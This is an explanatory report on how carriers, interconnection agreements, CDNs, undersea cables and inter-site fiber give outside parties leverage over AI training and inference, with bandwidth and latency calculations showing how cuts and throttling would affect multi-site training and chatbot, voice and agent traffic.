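# Network carriers and interconnects as levers over AI training and inference

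## What connects an AI data center to its users and to other data centers?

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds many thousands of specialised chips. In training, the chips process very large amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. Both depend on cables that leave the building. Users reach a model over these cables, and a company that trains one model at several sites needs them to keep the sites in sync. Other companies own much of the cable and the equipment along it, and states license and supervise those companies. A carrier is a company that transports data for others over fiber, radio or satellite. Its place on the path gives it a lever, a practical ability to change what the data center can do.

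Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, in bits (b) or bytes (B, eight bits each). Latency is the delay before data sent from one end arrives at the other. Adding equipment increases bandwidth, but distance sets a minimum latency because light in glass travels only about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A typed question and its answer total a few thousand bytes, so a chatbot's user notices delay but hardly ever bandwidth. Training moves far more data. *How backbone networks support AI infrastructure*, from Arelion, a carrier that sells long-distance capacity, describes training traffic as large bursts between data centers and inference traffic as smaller flows that need low latency and spare routes.

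### The path of a request

MPR News' *Cloudflare resolves outage that impacted thousands, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025) describes the companies that sit between a device and a website, which most people picture as directly connected. When someone speaks a question to ChatGPT on a phone, the phone sends the request by radio to a nearby mast, which passes it into the network of the access provider, the mobile operator or home internet company that the user pays. The access provider usually runs the radio equipment or the line into the home. It can stop or slow everything the user sends, but only for its own customers, and a user with both a mobile contract and a home line can switch between them.

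The phone also needs a numerical address for the request. It gets one through the domain name system (DNS), in which a server called a resolver receives a name such as chatgpt.com and returns the address. Most phones use the access provider's resolver unless the owner changes the setting, so the provider can see which names its customers look up and can withhold an answer. German providers withhold answers for some sites that infringe copyright, according to *Net Neutrality in Germany* (2026), the yearly report of the German telecoms regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. EU law otherwise forbids access providers to block or slow particular services, with exceptions for legal orders, network security and congestion.

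Few access providers have their own line to an AI company's data center, so a user's request usually has to pass into another network at an interconnection, the physical junction and agreement through which two separate networks exchange traffic. Each network is an autonomous system, which BEREC (2024), the body of European telecoms regulators, defines as a self-contained network of routers under a single entity's control. Routers forward data toward its destination, and they learn routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). An operator's routers announce to neighboring networks which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbors add their own number to the path and pass the announcement on. There is no central map, so each router builds its table of routes from the announcements it receives. If an operator withdraws its announcements, its servers keep running but nobody outside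 can send anything to them. If a neighbor ignores an announcement, only the routes through that neighbor's network are closed. A false announcement can pull traffic into a network that should not carry it.

Most of these junctions are governed by one of two kinds of agreement, transit or peering. A transit provider sells its customer a route to the entire internet. Peering covers only traffic between the two networks and their customers, as WIK's *Competitive conditions on transit and peering markets* explains. Peering partners can connect directly, with a private cable between their routers, or through an internet exchange point, a shared facility where many networks meet. BEREC surveyed European access providers in autumn 2023 and received 113 usable replies. For the third of respondents with the most incoming traffic, 37% of that traffic came over direct peering, 32% over transit and 27%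 from other companies' content servers inside the provider's own network, which leaves only a few percent for exchange points.

The share of peering that is paid depends on whether one counts agreements or traffic. *Telekom Annual General Meeting 2026*, by epicenter.works, a digital rights group that campaigns against peering charges, cites a 2021 figure that 99.9996% of peering agreements are free. But according to the French regulator's data, which BEREC reproduces, paid peering accounted for about 46% of incoming peering traffic in France in 2022. If both figures are right, a small number of paid agreements carry a great deal of traffic.

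Agreements between networks can affect latency more than distance does. Latency from Tbilisi can be lower to Frankfurt, about 2,900 km away, than to Yerevan, about 265 km away. According to Obosyan in *The Internet's New Builders*, this is because traffic for Armenia can leave Georgia and cross Turkey before it returns, although direct fiber runs toward the Armenian border. Georgia has an exchange point, but its two largest operators have not joined, so traffic between them also routinely leaves the country and comes back. Obosyan runs a rival Georgian provider and has an interest in the matter, but the latency gap is still hard to explain by geography. These detours give foreign operators a chance to interrupt or watch traffic between neighbors.

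Many services put a content delivery network (CDN) between users and their own machines. A CDN company keeps copies of web pages in many cities and serves each visitor from a nearby one. Stored copies are of little use to a chatbot because its answers are mostly new, but CDN companies also block attacks and direct users to suitable servers. *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale*, by OpenAI engineers Zhang and McDonald (2026), describes this arrangement for spoken conversations. Cloudflare, a large CDN company, directs the first request to a nearby cluster of OpenAI's servers. The reply gives the phone the address of a relay, also near the user, where the audio enters OpenAI's network. The relay reads only the data it needs to forward the audio and does not decrypt the sound. A server further inside the network holds the keys, decrypts the audio and passes it to the systems that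 run the model.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's part of many such paths failed. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that the company distributes to all its machines, which crashed the software that forwards traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that most traffic flowed again after about three hours and everything worked after just under six. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that about 20% of the world's websites use Cloudflare. The outage was an accident, but whoever controls that configuration could cause one deliberately. They could also read traffic, because a visitor's encrypted connection ends on Cloudflare's machines, which then fetch what they need from the customer's own server.

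The last stretch runs over the private network of the AI company or a cloud company. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the big cloud companies for global reach, though both are now building their own networks between critical data centers. Whoever runs that stretch can interrupt service for every user at once, which no single access provider can do.

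### The path of a training update

Microsoft built data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta that can train one model together. It chose distant sites because no single site offered enough land and power. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that each chip computes a correction to the model from its own slice of the data, then all the chips share their corrections and update the model at the same moment. If any part of this exchange, called synchronization, is slow, the other chips sit idle. OpenAI says that its chips also train in lockstep, and that a single failed link inside a cluster could previously crash the whole job.

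A correction leaves its chip over very short links inside a rack of up to 72 chips. It then crosses the building's network, which Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) rates at 800 Gb/s from chip to chip. Microsoft owns all of this, and no outside carrier is involved. At the edge of the site, optical equipment converts the data to light and sends it over the inter-site link, the fiber connection between two data centers.

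Fibers usually work in pairs, one strand for each direction. Each strand carries many wavelengths (colors of light), and each wavelength is a separate channel. In a trial on a transpacific cable, the equipment maker Ciena sent 800 Gb/s on a single wavelength and reached 18 Tb/s on a whole pair. To compare that with a training update, one can use a formula from Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*. Engineers call the corrections gradients, and the size of a full set is roughly

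S = P × s,

where P is the number of parameters and s the number of bytes per value. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each gives 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A single 800 Gb/s wavelength would need 20 seconds to carry that, and an 18 Tb/s pair a little under one second. The traffic in a real run also depends on how the chips divide the work and which sites exchange what, so the figures give only a sense of scale. They do show why Arelion's view of training as fairly insensitive to latency needs a qualification. Arelion's reason is that most of the processing stays inside one data center, and that no longer holds when two distant sites update a model in step.

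Microsoft uses dedicated fiber for this link, some of it new and some acquired years ago and repurposed. The company says its network has 120,000 fiber miles. A fiber mile is normally a mile of one strand, and a route can hold many strands. The American fiber company Zayo, for example, counts more than 15 million fiber miles in a program of 8,000 route miles, an average of nearly 1,900 strands along each mile.

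A company without its own fiber can lease dark fiber or buy a carrier-run ("lit") service. Dark fiber comes without transmission equipment, so the customer supplies and runs its own. With a lit service, the carrier supplies the equipment and sells a set amount of bandwidth. Verizon offers both under its billion-dollar agreement with Google, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*. The staff of a lit service can reduce a customer's bandwidth from a control room. The owner of leased dark fiber can't do this, because the customer runs the equipment, but can still disconnect the cable.

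The word "interconnect" has several meanings in this field. Avesani and colleagues use it for the wiring between chips, while BEREC uses it for junctions and agreements between networks. Carriers also use it for long-distance lines. For example, IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects* covers lines that the South Korean carrier KT runs between AI data centers. Below, this report uses "interconnection" only in BEREC's sense and calls any line between two data centers an "inter-site link."

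### Undersea cables and national gateways

A request from another continent almost certainly travels through an undersea cable, since these cables carry more than 95% of intercontinental traffic, according to Meta's *Taking the plunge* (2025). TeleGeography, a research firm, counts 596 cable systems in service, 96 of which land in the United States. Private companies own most cable systems, alone or in consortia, according to CSIS's *Safeguarding Subsea Cables*. The owners now include the large cloud and content companies.

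Undersea fibers need repeaters to boost the signal roughly every 100 km, according to Data Center Dynamics' *What is a submarine cable*. The cable ends on shore at a landing station, which can also power it and connect it to domestic networks. The cable's owner may not own the station, as the US Senate Commerce Committee points out. For example, Meta plans a cable called Aurora between New Jersey and Denmark that would land at an American station owned by NJFX and a Danish one owned by Arelion. Butler (2026), in *Meta Files Aurora Cable License for Denmark*, describes a 7,268 km cable with 24 fiber pairs of 20.7 Tb/s each. Light would take about 36 milliseconds to cross it. Meta also needs a license from the US government, and its application was still pending in August 2026.

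A national gateway is a point through which a country's international traffic passes and where the operator or the state can filter it. It may be a landing station, a fiber crossing at a land border or a state-owned carrier's exchange. A country with two cables and one licensed international carrier has few gateways, and its government has only one company to instruct. The United States has 96 cables and no comparable concentration. A request that stays within one country need not pass through a gateway unless the country's networks interconnect abroad, as Georgia's do.

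### Cutting, throttling, monitoring and refusing to connect

Cutting a link stops all its traffic. This can be done by severing the fiber, switching off a port or deleting the routes. The people at both ends notice at once, even if they cannot immediately tell sabotage from a fault.

Throttling means deliberately reducing the bandwidth available to some traffic. The Swiss carrier Swisscom throttled its peering link with Init7, a small transit provider, after Init7 refused terms that would have charged it for sending much more traffic than it received. BEREC records that Init7 then lost a major customer, a television streaming company, to Swisscom. The Swiss regulator provisionally ordered Swisscom to restore the old terms. A carrier can achieve much the same result by not expanding a link as its traffic grows, which looks like ordinary congestion from outside. Consumer and digital rights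 groups, including epicenter.works, accuse Deutsche Telekom of degrading connections to sell better ones. Bundesnetzagentur was still examining their complaint about undersized interconnection links when its reporting year ended in April 2026.

Monitoring doesn't disrupt the service, so the target may never learn of it. A company whose machines decrypt the traffic can read the content, while a carrier that relays the traffic encrypted can see only its sizes, times and endpoints.

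A network refuses interconnection when it declines to open, enlarge or renew a junction. The other network may still get its traffic through by a different route. Meta's direct link with Deutsche Telekom ended in 2024 after a long dispute over fees, and each company blames the other. Meta's traffic now reaches Telekom's customers through a transit provider, and two months after the change the German regulator had seen no sign of problems. But in February 2026 a court in Düsseldorf held that a Meta subsidiary owed Telekom more than €30 million for the peering, according to Steptoe's *What is a fair share of cost between network operators*. Meta was large enough to find another route and absorb the cost. Init7 was much less able to do so. BEREC lists a network's size and the ease of replacing peering with transit among the factors that determine bargaining power.

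## What happens to training across several sites when a link is slowed or cut?

Electricity is the main reason to spread training over several sites, as Microsoft has done. Training clusters could reach 10 gigawatts (GW) by the end of the decade, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by the research organization Epoch AI. No American power plant has that much capacity. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but 5 GW would take some work. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. A company can instead build smaller data centers in several regions, each near a power plant with spare capacity. In an earlier forecast, Epoch AI estimated that the best-resourced American company could gather about 8 GW this way by 2030, compared with 1 to 5 GW on one campus.

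Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a large campus where they can get enough electricity, because long links add complexity and points of failure. They also let whoever controls the fiber between the sites slow the training.

### Why every site waits for the slowest link

The simplest way to share a run between sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model. For every step, the operator's software splits a batch of training text among the sites in proportion to their computing power. The sites then exchange their gradients, much as chips do, and apply the same average to their own copies. In synchronous training, no site starts the next batch until this exchange ends, so a slow link delays every site. Slow chips have the same effect. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, point out that a single chip running 10% slow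 makes the whole run 10% slower.

The length of the exchange depends on the distance and on the amount of data:

synchronization time = propagation delay + data size / bandwidth

Propagation delay is the minimum latency set by distance, about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber. A carrier can reduce bandwidth to any level, but it can add delay only by holding data in its equipment or sending it over a longer route. A 1,000 km detour adds just 5 milliseconds.

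Simulations also show that training is more sensitive to bandwidth than to latency. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) simulated the training of Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, across two data centers. Latency between 4 and 128 milliseconds made little difference, while low bandwidth slowed the run heavily. Latency matters more as links get faster, because the data then takes less time to send. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) reports this effect in simulations of two sites up to 1,000 km apart. Patel and colleagues expect latency to become the limit in the long run, since extra fibers cost little once a trench is open. That forecast concerns companies with plenty of fiber, whereas a company whose carrier has taken away most of its bandwidth faces the low-bandwidth conditions simulated in *CrossPipe*.

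### A 10-gigawatt run, at full speed and throttled

Epoch AI worked out a hypothetical training run large enough to need many sites. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of text), in batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Bigger batches would mean fewer exchanges between sites, but above a certain size they hardly improve the corrections to the model. At 1.1 billion tokens each, the run would need about 1.8 million batches, and finishing in 100 days would leave 4.8 seconds of computing per batch.

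At 16 bits per parameter, a full set of gradients comes to 1.15 petabits (Pb, 1,000 terabits each). The links carry 6 Pb/s in each direction, so one exchange takes

4,800 km × 5 µs/km + 1.15 Pb / 6 Pb/s = 0.024 s + 0.192 s ≈ 0.22 s.

Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, these would add less than 5% to the run's length. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is to lay the fiber and $120 million is for switches. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, excluding the chips. A capacity of 6 Pb/s is 30 times that of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but it no longer looks unusual for links on land. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 Pb/s as example capacities between two of the regions that the company is joining into large AI clusters.

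Epoch AI doesn't consider throttling, but the same formula shows its effect. The table assumes that a carrier throttles the links for the entire run.

| Bandwidth left | Time per exchange | Time per step, no overlap | Length of run, no overlap | Length of run, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (6 Pb/s) | 0.22 s | 5.0 s | 105 days | 100 days |
| 25% | 0.79 s | 5.6 s | 117 days | 100 days |
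| 10% | 1.9 s | 6.7 s | 140 days | 100 days |
| 4% | 4.8 s | 9.6 s | 200 days | 100 days |
| 1% | 19 s | 24 s | 500 days | 400 days |

"Overlap" means that chips compute while the network sends. Some overlap is normal, because the software computes gradients from the model's last layer back to its first and can send the last layer's gradients while it computes the rest. Overlap can't cover all of the sending time, so a real run would fall between the last two columns. At 10% of the bandwidth, the run might lose weeks or almost nothing, depending on the overlap. At 1%, each step takes four to five times as long regardless of overlap. A carrier that throttles the link for one day can delay the run by at most about one day.

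The run withstands so much throttling because Epoch AI gave its links ample bandwidth. A company with less bandwidth could tolerate less throttling. In its earlier forecast, Epoch AI calculated that a model with 16 trillion parameters would need about 5 seconds per exchange if each site used a single 51.2 Tb/s switch. Halving that bandwidth would add almost another 5 seconds to every exchange.

A carrier needs to control only one link in the ring to slow the whole exchange. The software divides the gradients into 23 parts, and each part travels from site to site, collecting contributions, until every site has the total. Every link carries nearly a full set of gradients in each direction during an exchange. Throttling one link to 1% therefore delays the exchange about as much as throttling all 23, at least until the operator stops using that link.

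### One cut, two cuts and a slow link

Cutting one link turns the ring into a line. Every site can still reach every other, and the remaining links are as fast as before. If the software kept its ring pattern, traffic for the missing link would have to travel back along the whole line, roughly doubling the load on each link and bringing the exchange to a little over 0.4 seconds. A schedule designed for a line avoids this. Both end sites start sending running totals at the same time, and each site adds the totals arriving from the left and right to its own gradients. Each link then carries one full set of gradients in each direction, about the same load as in the ring.

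A second cut anywhere else splits the line into two groups with no dedicated path between them, so the sites cannot finish exchanging gradients. Cutting the links on both sides of the smallest site removes about 3% of the computing power, while cutting two links on opposite sides of the ring leaves groups of 11 and 12 sites. The public internet is too slow to replace the lost links. Epoch AI takes 10 Gb/s as a typical business connection, and sending one set of gradients at that speed would take about 32 hours.

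Switching to another route also takes time. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross*, emulated two data centers in software and discarded all traffic on one of the routes between them. With BGP's default settings, a router drops a neighbor only after receiving nothing from it for 180 seconds, and the connection stayed down for about that long. With a protocol that checks the link every 10 milliseconds, the connection recovered in about 110 milliseconds. In Epoch AI's run, a 180-second outage would lose about 36 of 1.8 million steps, which is a small loss provided the training software waits for the connection to recover and doesn't treat the outage as a crash.

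Severe throttling can do more harm than a cut. A ring with one severed link can finish its exchange in under half a second, while a ring that keeps using a link at 1% of its bandwidth needs 19 seconds. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) found the same effect in a simulation of 96 chips inside one cluster. When one link lost 75% of its bandwidth, training slowed by up to 34.8% on average, depending on how the chips divided the work. A 25% loss slowed training by no more than 1.8% on average. A complete failure could slow training less than a 75% loss did, because the network then sent the link's traffic over healthy links.

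Slow links are harder to detect than dead ones, and according to *MCCL* (2026) degraded parts can hold a job back for thousands of steps. But an operator who measures each link can switch off a bad one. Throttling then does lasting damage only if it affects every available route, or if it is too mild to notice, in which case the damage is small. If a run uses two sites with only one route between them, the operator has no other route to switch to.

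### What companies have measured and what they have only described

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has measured how much distance slows training. It trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data center, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Data took 21 milliseconds to make a round trip between the sites. The two-site run reached over 96% of the single-site speed, and the share of the chips' theoretical computing power that went into training fell from 51% to 49%.

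Two techniques kept the loss small. The chips at each site added up their gradients first, so that only the combined result had to cross the long link, and the software sent it in pieces while the chips kept computing. NVIDIA tested its own software and doesn't give the link's bandwidth or the length of the run. The test is good evidence that 1,000 km of distance need not matter much, but it doesn't show how much throttling the run could have tolerated.

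Google has trained across data centers for longer. Its first *Gemini* (2023) report describes training its largest model at the time synchronously in several data centers, with data parallelism between large groups of chips. Google again used several data centers for Gemini 2.5, with groups of 8,960 chips. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97% for a similar measure on the first Gemini, which was trained at a smaller scale. Google measured these figures in production, but they cover every kind of hardware failure, so the remaining 7% of the Gemini 2.5 run doesn't measure the time lost to distance between sites.

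The distances may also have been short. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 used two to four neighboring buildings. Patel and colleagues describe a group of four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three about 15 miles from each other and the fourth about 50 miles away.

Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta is far longer, but the evidence for it is weaker. Microsoft calls its dedicated network an AI wide area network and uses it to extend the networks inside each site and to reach older supercomputers. Engineers can now assign training traffic to the connections inside a rack, the site's network or the long-distance network, depending on its requirements. Previously, all training traffic had to use one kind of network. Microsoft says it tuned the routing to make connections as direct as possible, and that the new fiber increased its total fiber mileage by more than 25% in a year.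 It calls the network congestion-free and says that linked sites can finish jobs in weeks that used to take months.

All of this is the company's own description. Neither account gives the bandwidth between the two sites, the efficiency of an actual run or the number of separate routes. The number of routes matters most because it determines whether one cut could stop a joint run.

Meta's account of Prometheus, a 1 GW cluster still under construction at the time, likewise describes a design, but it explains a choice that affects how failures spread. Meta can connect the switches in two regions one to one, which is simple to manage but concentrates the damage when something fails. It can also spread each switch's links over many switches at the other end, so that one failure takes a little capacity from each. Spreading the links protects against broken switches, but not against an excavator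 or a saboteur if all the fibers share a trench.

### Dividing the work so that it needs less bandwidth

Data parallelism needs a lot of bandwidth because a full set of gradients has to cross the link at every step. In pipeline parallelism, each site instead holds some of the model's layers. It sends its intermediate results to the site with the next layers, which sends corrections back. For large models, this can be much less data. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with only 4 GB/s between the sites, the pipeline was up to three times as fast as data parallelism. At 64 GB/s (512 Gb/s, less than one 800 Gb/s wavelength on a single fiber can carry), the pipeline took 1.3 times as long as training at a single site.

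Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, tested a pipeline on real equipment, though with only 64 Huawei chips, spread across three data center regions joined by links of 3.2 Tb/s over 120 km. Their schedule cut the chips' idle time by up to 79% compared with a standard one and shortened each step by about 9%. They also reduced the speed of one switch port from 400 to 200 Gb/s while data was flowing, and no packets were lost because the equipment signaled the senders to slow down. The protocol that moves data between AI chips works badly when packets are lost, so a carrier that throttles by discarding packets could do more damage than the lost bandwidth suggests.

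With data parallelism, each site has a whole model and can continue alone after a cut. In a pipeline split across sites, no site has all the layers, so a single cut between two sites stops both. An operator who uses such a pipeline to prepare for throttling therefore becomes more exposed to cuts.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is easier to divide between sites. One site can generate the attempts while another does the training. The sites exchange new parameters and finished attempts, and their chips don't have to average gradients across the link. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement between two data centers. With the older transfer method, each chip that generated attempts waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters in a step of about 68 seconds. A better method shortened the step to 60 seconds. Epoch AI expects much of the work in a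 10 GW cluster to be of this kind. It chose pure pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text, as the worst case for the network.

### What a cut leaves intact

When a cut link interrupts a training run, the operator can resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and everything else needed to continue. The software saves checkpoints at intervals, so the run repeats only the steps since the last one. Large runs already depend on checkpoints because failures are frequent. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that the cluster of 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B failed about once every three hours, and that recovery could take tens of minutes. One short cut would add little to this disruption, but repeated cuts would add more, since losing half an hour in every three hours would waste a sixth of the computing time.

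Engineers have made many failures less disruptive. When some chips fail, Google's software continues training on the rest at about 97% of full speed. Training Gemini 2.5 this way lost tens of seconds per interruption, whereas earlier runs waited ten minutes or more for replacement machines. Google describes this method for local faults, not for the loss of a data center, which would remove far more computing power. The method should still work for data-parallel sites, because each remaining site has a complete copy of the model.

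OpenAI has had similar success with broken links inside its clusters. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) reports many network failures during production training, but very few stopped a job or slowed it much. OpenAI's system spreads each chip's traffic over several ports and paths at once, but far fewer paths connect sites hundreds of kilometers apart.

If a cut lasts, the operator has to decide what the separated sites should do. In Epoch AI's ring, the larger half could continue the run alone, taking about twice as long for each batch. If both halves continued, they would produce two different models, and Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had worked out how to merge large models trained apart. Low-communication training has sites train separately as part of the method. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), three supercomputers trained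 a small model this way, and sites left the run four times without any loss of training data. The separated sites can also turn to other work, such as smaller models, reinforcement learning or inference, so the company keeps using its chips while its largest model is delayed.

Training on a single campus barely depends on outside carriers, because the outside links bring in little more than training data and instructions. At four bytes per token, the 2,000 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's example come to 8 petabytes. Delivering them evenly over 100 days would take about 7.4 Gb/s, roughly a millionth of the bandwidth that the sites in the ring need between them. The company could also load the data before the run begins. A carrier that cut off the campus would lock out remote engineers and prevent the finished model from being sent out over the network, but the chips could keep training.

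## What kind of connection does serving a model to users need?

Unlike training on a single campus, inference needs a working network connection to every user for as long as the service runs. A low-bandwidth connection can be enough for text.

### How much data a million written replies take

Seventeen bits are enough to pick one token out of 131,072, which is about the size of a large model's vocabulary. If a service writes a million replies at once, each at 50 tokens per second, the replies contain

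1,000,000 × 50 tokens/s × 17 bits = 0.85 Gb/s.

Real services send far more than this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stream replies as a series of small messages, each of which wraps a few tokens in labels and other data (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports measurements made for 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards. Streamed replies took 398 to 440 bytes per token, about 200 times the 17 bits. At that rate the million replies need roughly 160 to 176 Gb/s, still only about a fifth of the capacity of one 800 Gb/s wavelength.

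*From Prompts to Packets* (2025) found similar results for phone apps. Written replies from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot mostly arrived at less than 8 kilobytes per second, or 64 Gb/s for a million users at once. Gemini's peaks reached about 40 kilobytes per second. The same text sent through WhatsApp stayed below 2 kilobytes per second, so the choice of format accounts for much of the overhead. An AI company short of bandwidth could send its replies more compactly.

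Text is also a small part of all AI traffic. Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, said in early 2026 that AI processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day and generates about 77 exabytes (77 billion gigabytes) of traffic a month (om.co, *Say Hello to the Internet of AI*, 2026). Sending every one of those tokens to a user at 440 bytes each would produce about 1.3 exabytes a month, less than 2% of Hotard's figure. The 77 exabytes may be far from the true figure, because Nokia sells network equipment and Mauldin writes that nobody can separate AI demand from the rest of international traffic. But *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026), which recorded nearly 10,000 exchanges with AI models, also found that text moves far less data than images.

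### What throttling does to text

A reply streamed at 50 tokens per second needs 160 to 176 kb/s. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in roughly 6 tokens per second, which needs only about 20 kb/s. A carrier would therefore have to cut the capacity shared by a million simultaneous readers below about 20 Gb/s before text reached them more slowly than they could read it. *Peeling Back the Layers* (Kitsul, 2026) found that ChatGPT's packets were consistently smaller than the connection allowed, which suggests that the servers, rather than the network, limit the speed.

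Bouazizi reports results for a streamed chat on a very bad connection, with 1 Mb/s of bandwidth, 200 milliseconds of delay in each direction and some packet loss. The first words appeared after 1.8 seconds instead of 0.35, and the full reply took about 10 seconds instead of 7. A reply at 50 tokens per second needs only about a sixth of that bandwidth, so the delay and packet loss probably caused most of the slowdown.

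Throttling is therefore a weak lever against text. To make a written chatbot unusable, a carrier has to throttle it to almost nothing or block it, using methods described in a later section. Breaking the network path takes effect immediately. Kitsul found that ChatGPT's inference traffic travels over one connection that stays open, so losing it interrupts the reply until the browser can open another.

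### Voice, video, files and agents

Voice calls need a minimum bandwidth to work. In *Hello, GenAI?*, Cheng, Pathak and colleagues (2025) tested voice calls with six AI apps between February and May 2025. Meta's three apps used only 30 to 60 kb/s. Gemini needed more than 300 kb/s and Copilot more than 1.5 Mb/s, because both send the audio of a reply in large bursts. None of the six lowered its sound quality when bandwidth ran short, so below the minimum the speech lagged and then broke up. A carrier that limited each user to 1 Mb/s would have ruined Copilot's voice calls but left its written chat usable.

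The apps also differed in how they coped with a blocked server. WhatsApp had already opened connections to backup servers and switched in about 1.2 seconds, while Instagram and Messenger took about 4 seconds. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had no working backup, and ChatGPT's call didn't resume even after the researchers removed the block. Two of the researchers worked at Meta, whose apps did best. The tests predate OpenAI's account of its voice relays, so the result for ChatGPT may be out of date.

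All six apps took more than a second to start speaking on these calls, and the slowest took over eight, so users would not notice the latency added by a 1,000 km detour.

Live video needs more bandwidth than speech. *Chat with AI* (2025) tested video over a 10 Mb/s link. Once the video needed more than that, packets piled up and the delay of each frame grew rapidly. An app can avoid this by lowering the picture quality, or by converting the video to tokens on the phone and sending those. Bouazizi describes a test of the token method in which two models each answered 125 questions about video clips. Discarding up to 10% of the packets changed the number of correct answers by three at most, but at 30% the models did little better than guessing.

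Uploading a file takes at least its size divided by the bandwidth, so throttling raises that minimum proportionally. On the 1 Mb/s connection, a request that included a 1.3-megabyte video took about 50 seconds instead of 5. Sending 1.3 megabytes at 1 Mb/s takes only about 10 seconds, so delay and lost packets must account for most of the rest. Bouazizi found that the test software may have discarded about 7% of packets when set to discard 3%. Uploads are becoming more important to mobile carriers. Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026) found that they grew faster than downloads at 43 of 55 operators in 2025.

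An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and uses tools, such as web search, between the calls. The personal assistant in Bouazizi's account sent about 176 kilobytes and received 354 kilobytes per task. It sent that much because its requests to the model included the conversation so far, the standing instructions and descriptions of the tools. A million such agents, each running tasks back to back, would together send about 120 Gb/s and receive about 250 Gb/s.

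The assistant took 11.4 seconds per task on a normal connection and 26.6 seconds on the 1 Mb/s one. It took almost as long, 24.4 seconds, on a simulated high-orbit satellite link, which had far more bandwidth but 340 milliseconds of delay in each direction. Task times varied widely even without interference, from 5.4 to 31.2 seconds, so small differences mean little. An agent that makes many calls one after another has to wait through the delay each time, so if a carrier holds packets long enough to add 0.4 seconds to a round trip, 20 successive calls take at least 8 seconds longer.

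These conditions slowed the assistant, but all 200 of its tasks still succeeded. Its dependence on many network destinations may be a more serious weakness. It contacted 28 over the whole test, and a carrier that blocks one of them can disable a tool even while the model remains reachable.

### When two sites share the work of one reply

Inference can need as much bandwidth as some training if the operator splits a single reply between sites. A model produces a reply in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache. During decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, reading the cache at each step. Computing speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode, so the two stages suit different chips. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) lists Moonshot AI, NVIDIA and DeepSeek among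 the companies whose systems run the stages on separate groups of chips.

Those groups normally share a fast network inside one data center. If they are in different data centers, the cache has to cross the inter-site link before the answer can begin. In August 2026 Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, modelled this delay as

time to first token = prefill time + cache size / bandwidth + propagation delay.

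For example, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.16 seconds to prefill a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, which produces a 10.7-gigabyte cache. Sending the cache to a second site 1,000 km away takes another 8.6 seconds on a shared 10 Gb/s link, so the first token appears after 9.75 seconds. At 400 Gb/s, it appears after 1.38 seconds.

These figures are modelled, and Prasanna works for Lightstorm, a network operator that has an interest in selling such links. The figures are also based on an older design in which the model stores a separate set of results for each of its attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. Many newer models share stored results between heads (grouped-query attention), which can shrink the cache to an eighth of its size. The table applies Prasanna's formula to both designs.

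| Bandwidth | First token, older design | First token, cache one-eighth the size |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 1.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 2.0 s | 1.3 s |
| 10 Gb/s | 9.75 s | 2.2 s |
| 1 Gb/s | 87 s | 12 s |

An operator can avoid the delays in the lower rows by sending the prompt, which is only a few kilobytes, to the site that writes the answer and doing the prefill there. This is faster whenever sending the cache would take longer than 1.16 seconds, which happens below 74 Gb/s for the older design and about 9 Gb/s for the newer one. Throttling then adds at most the chip time for a second prefill, provided the second site has suitable chips to spare. Prasanna calculates that, at ordinary chip prices, recomputing the cache is already cheaper than sending it, unless chips are scarce or the operator can reuse the same cache many times.

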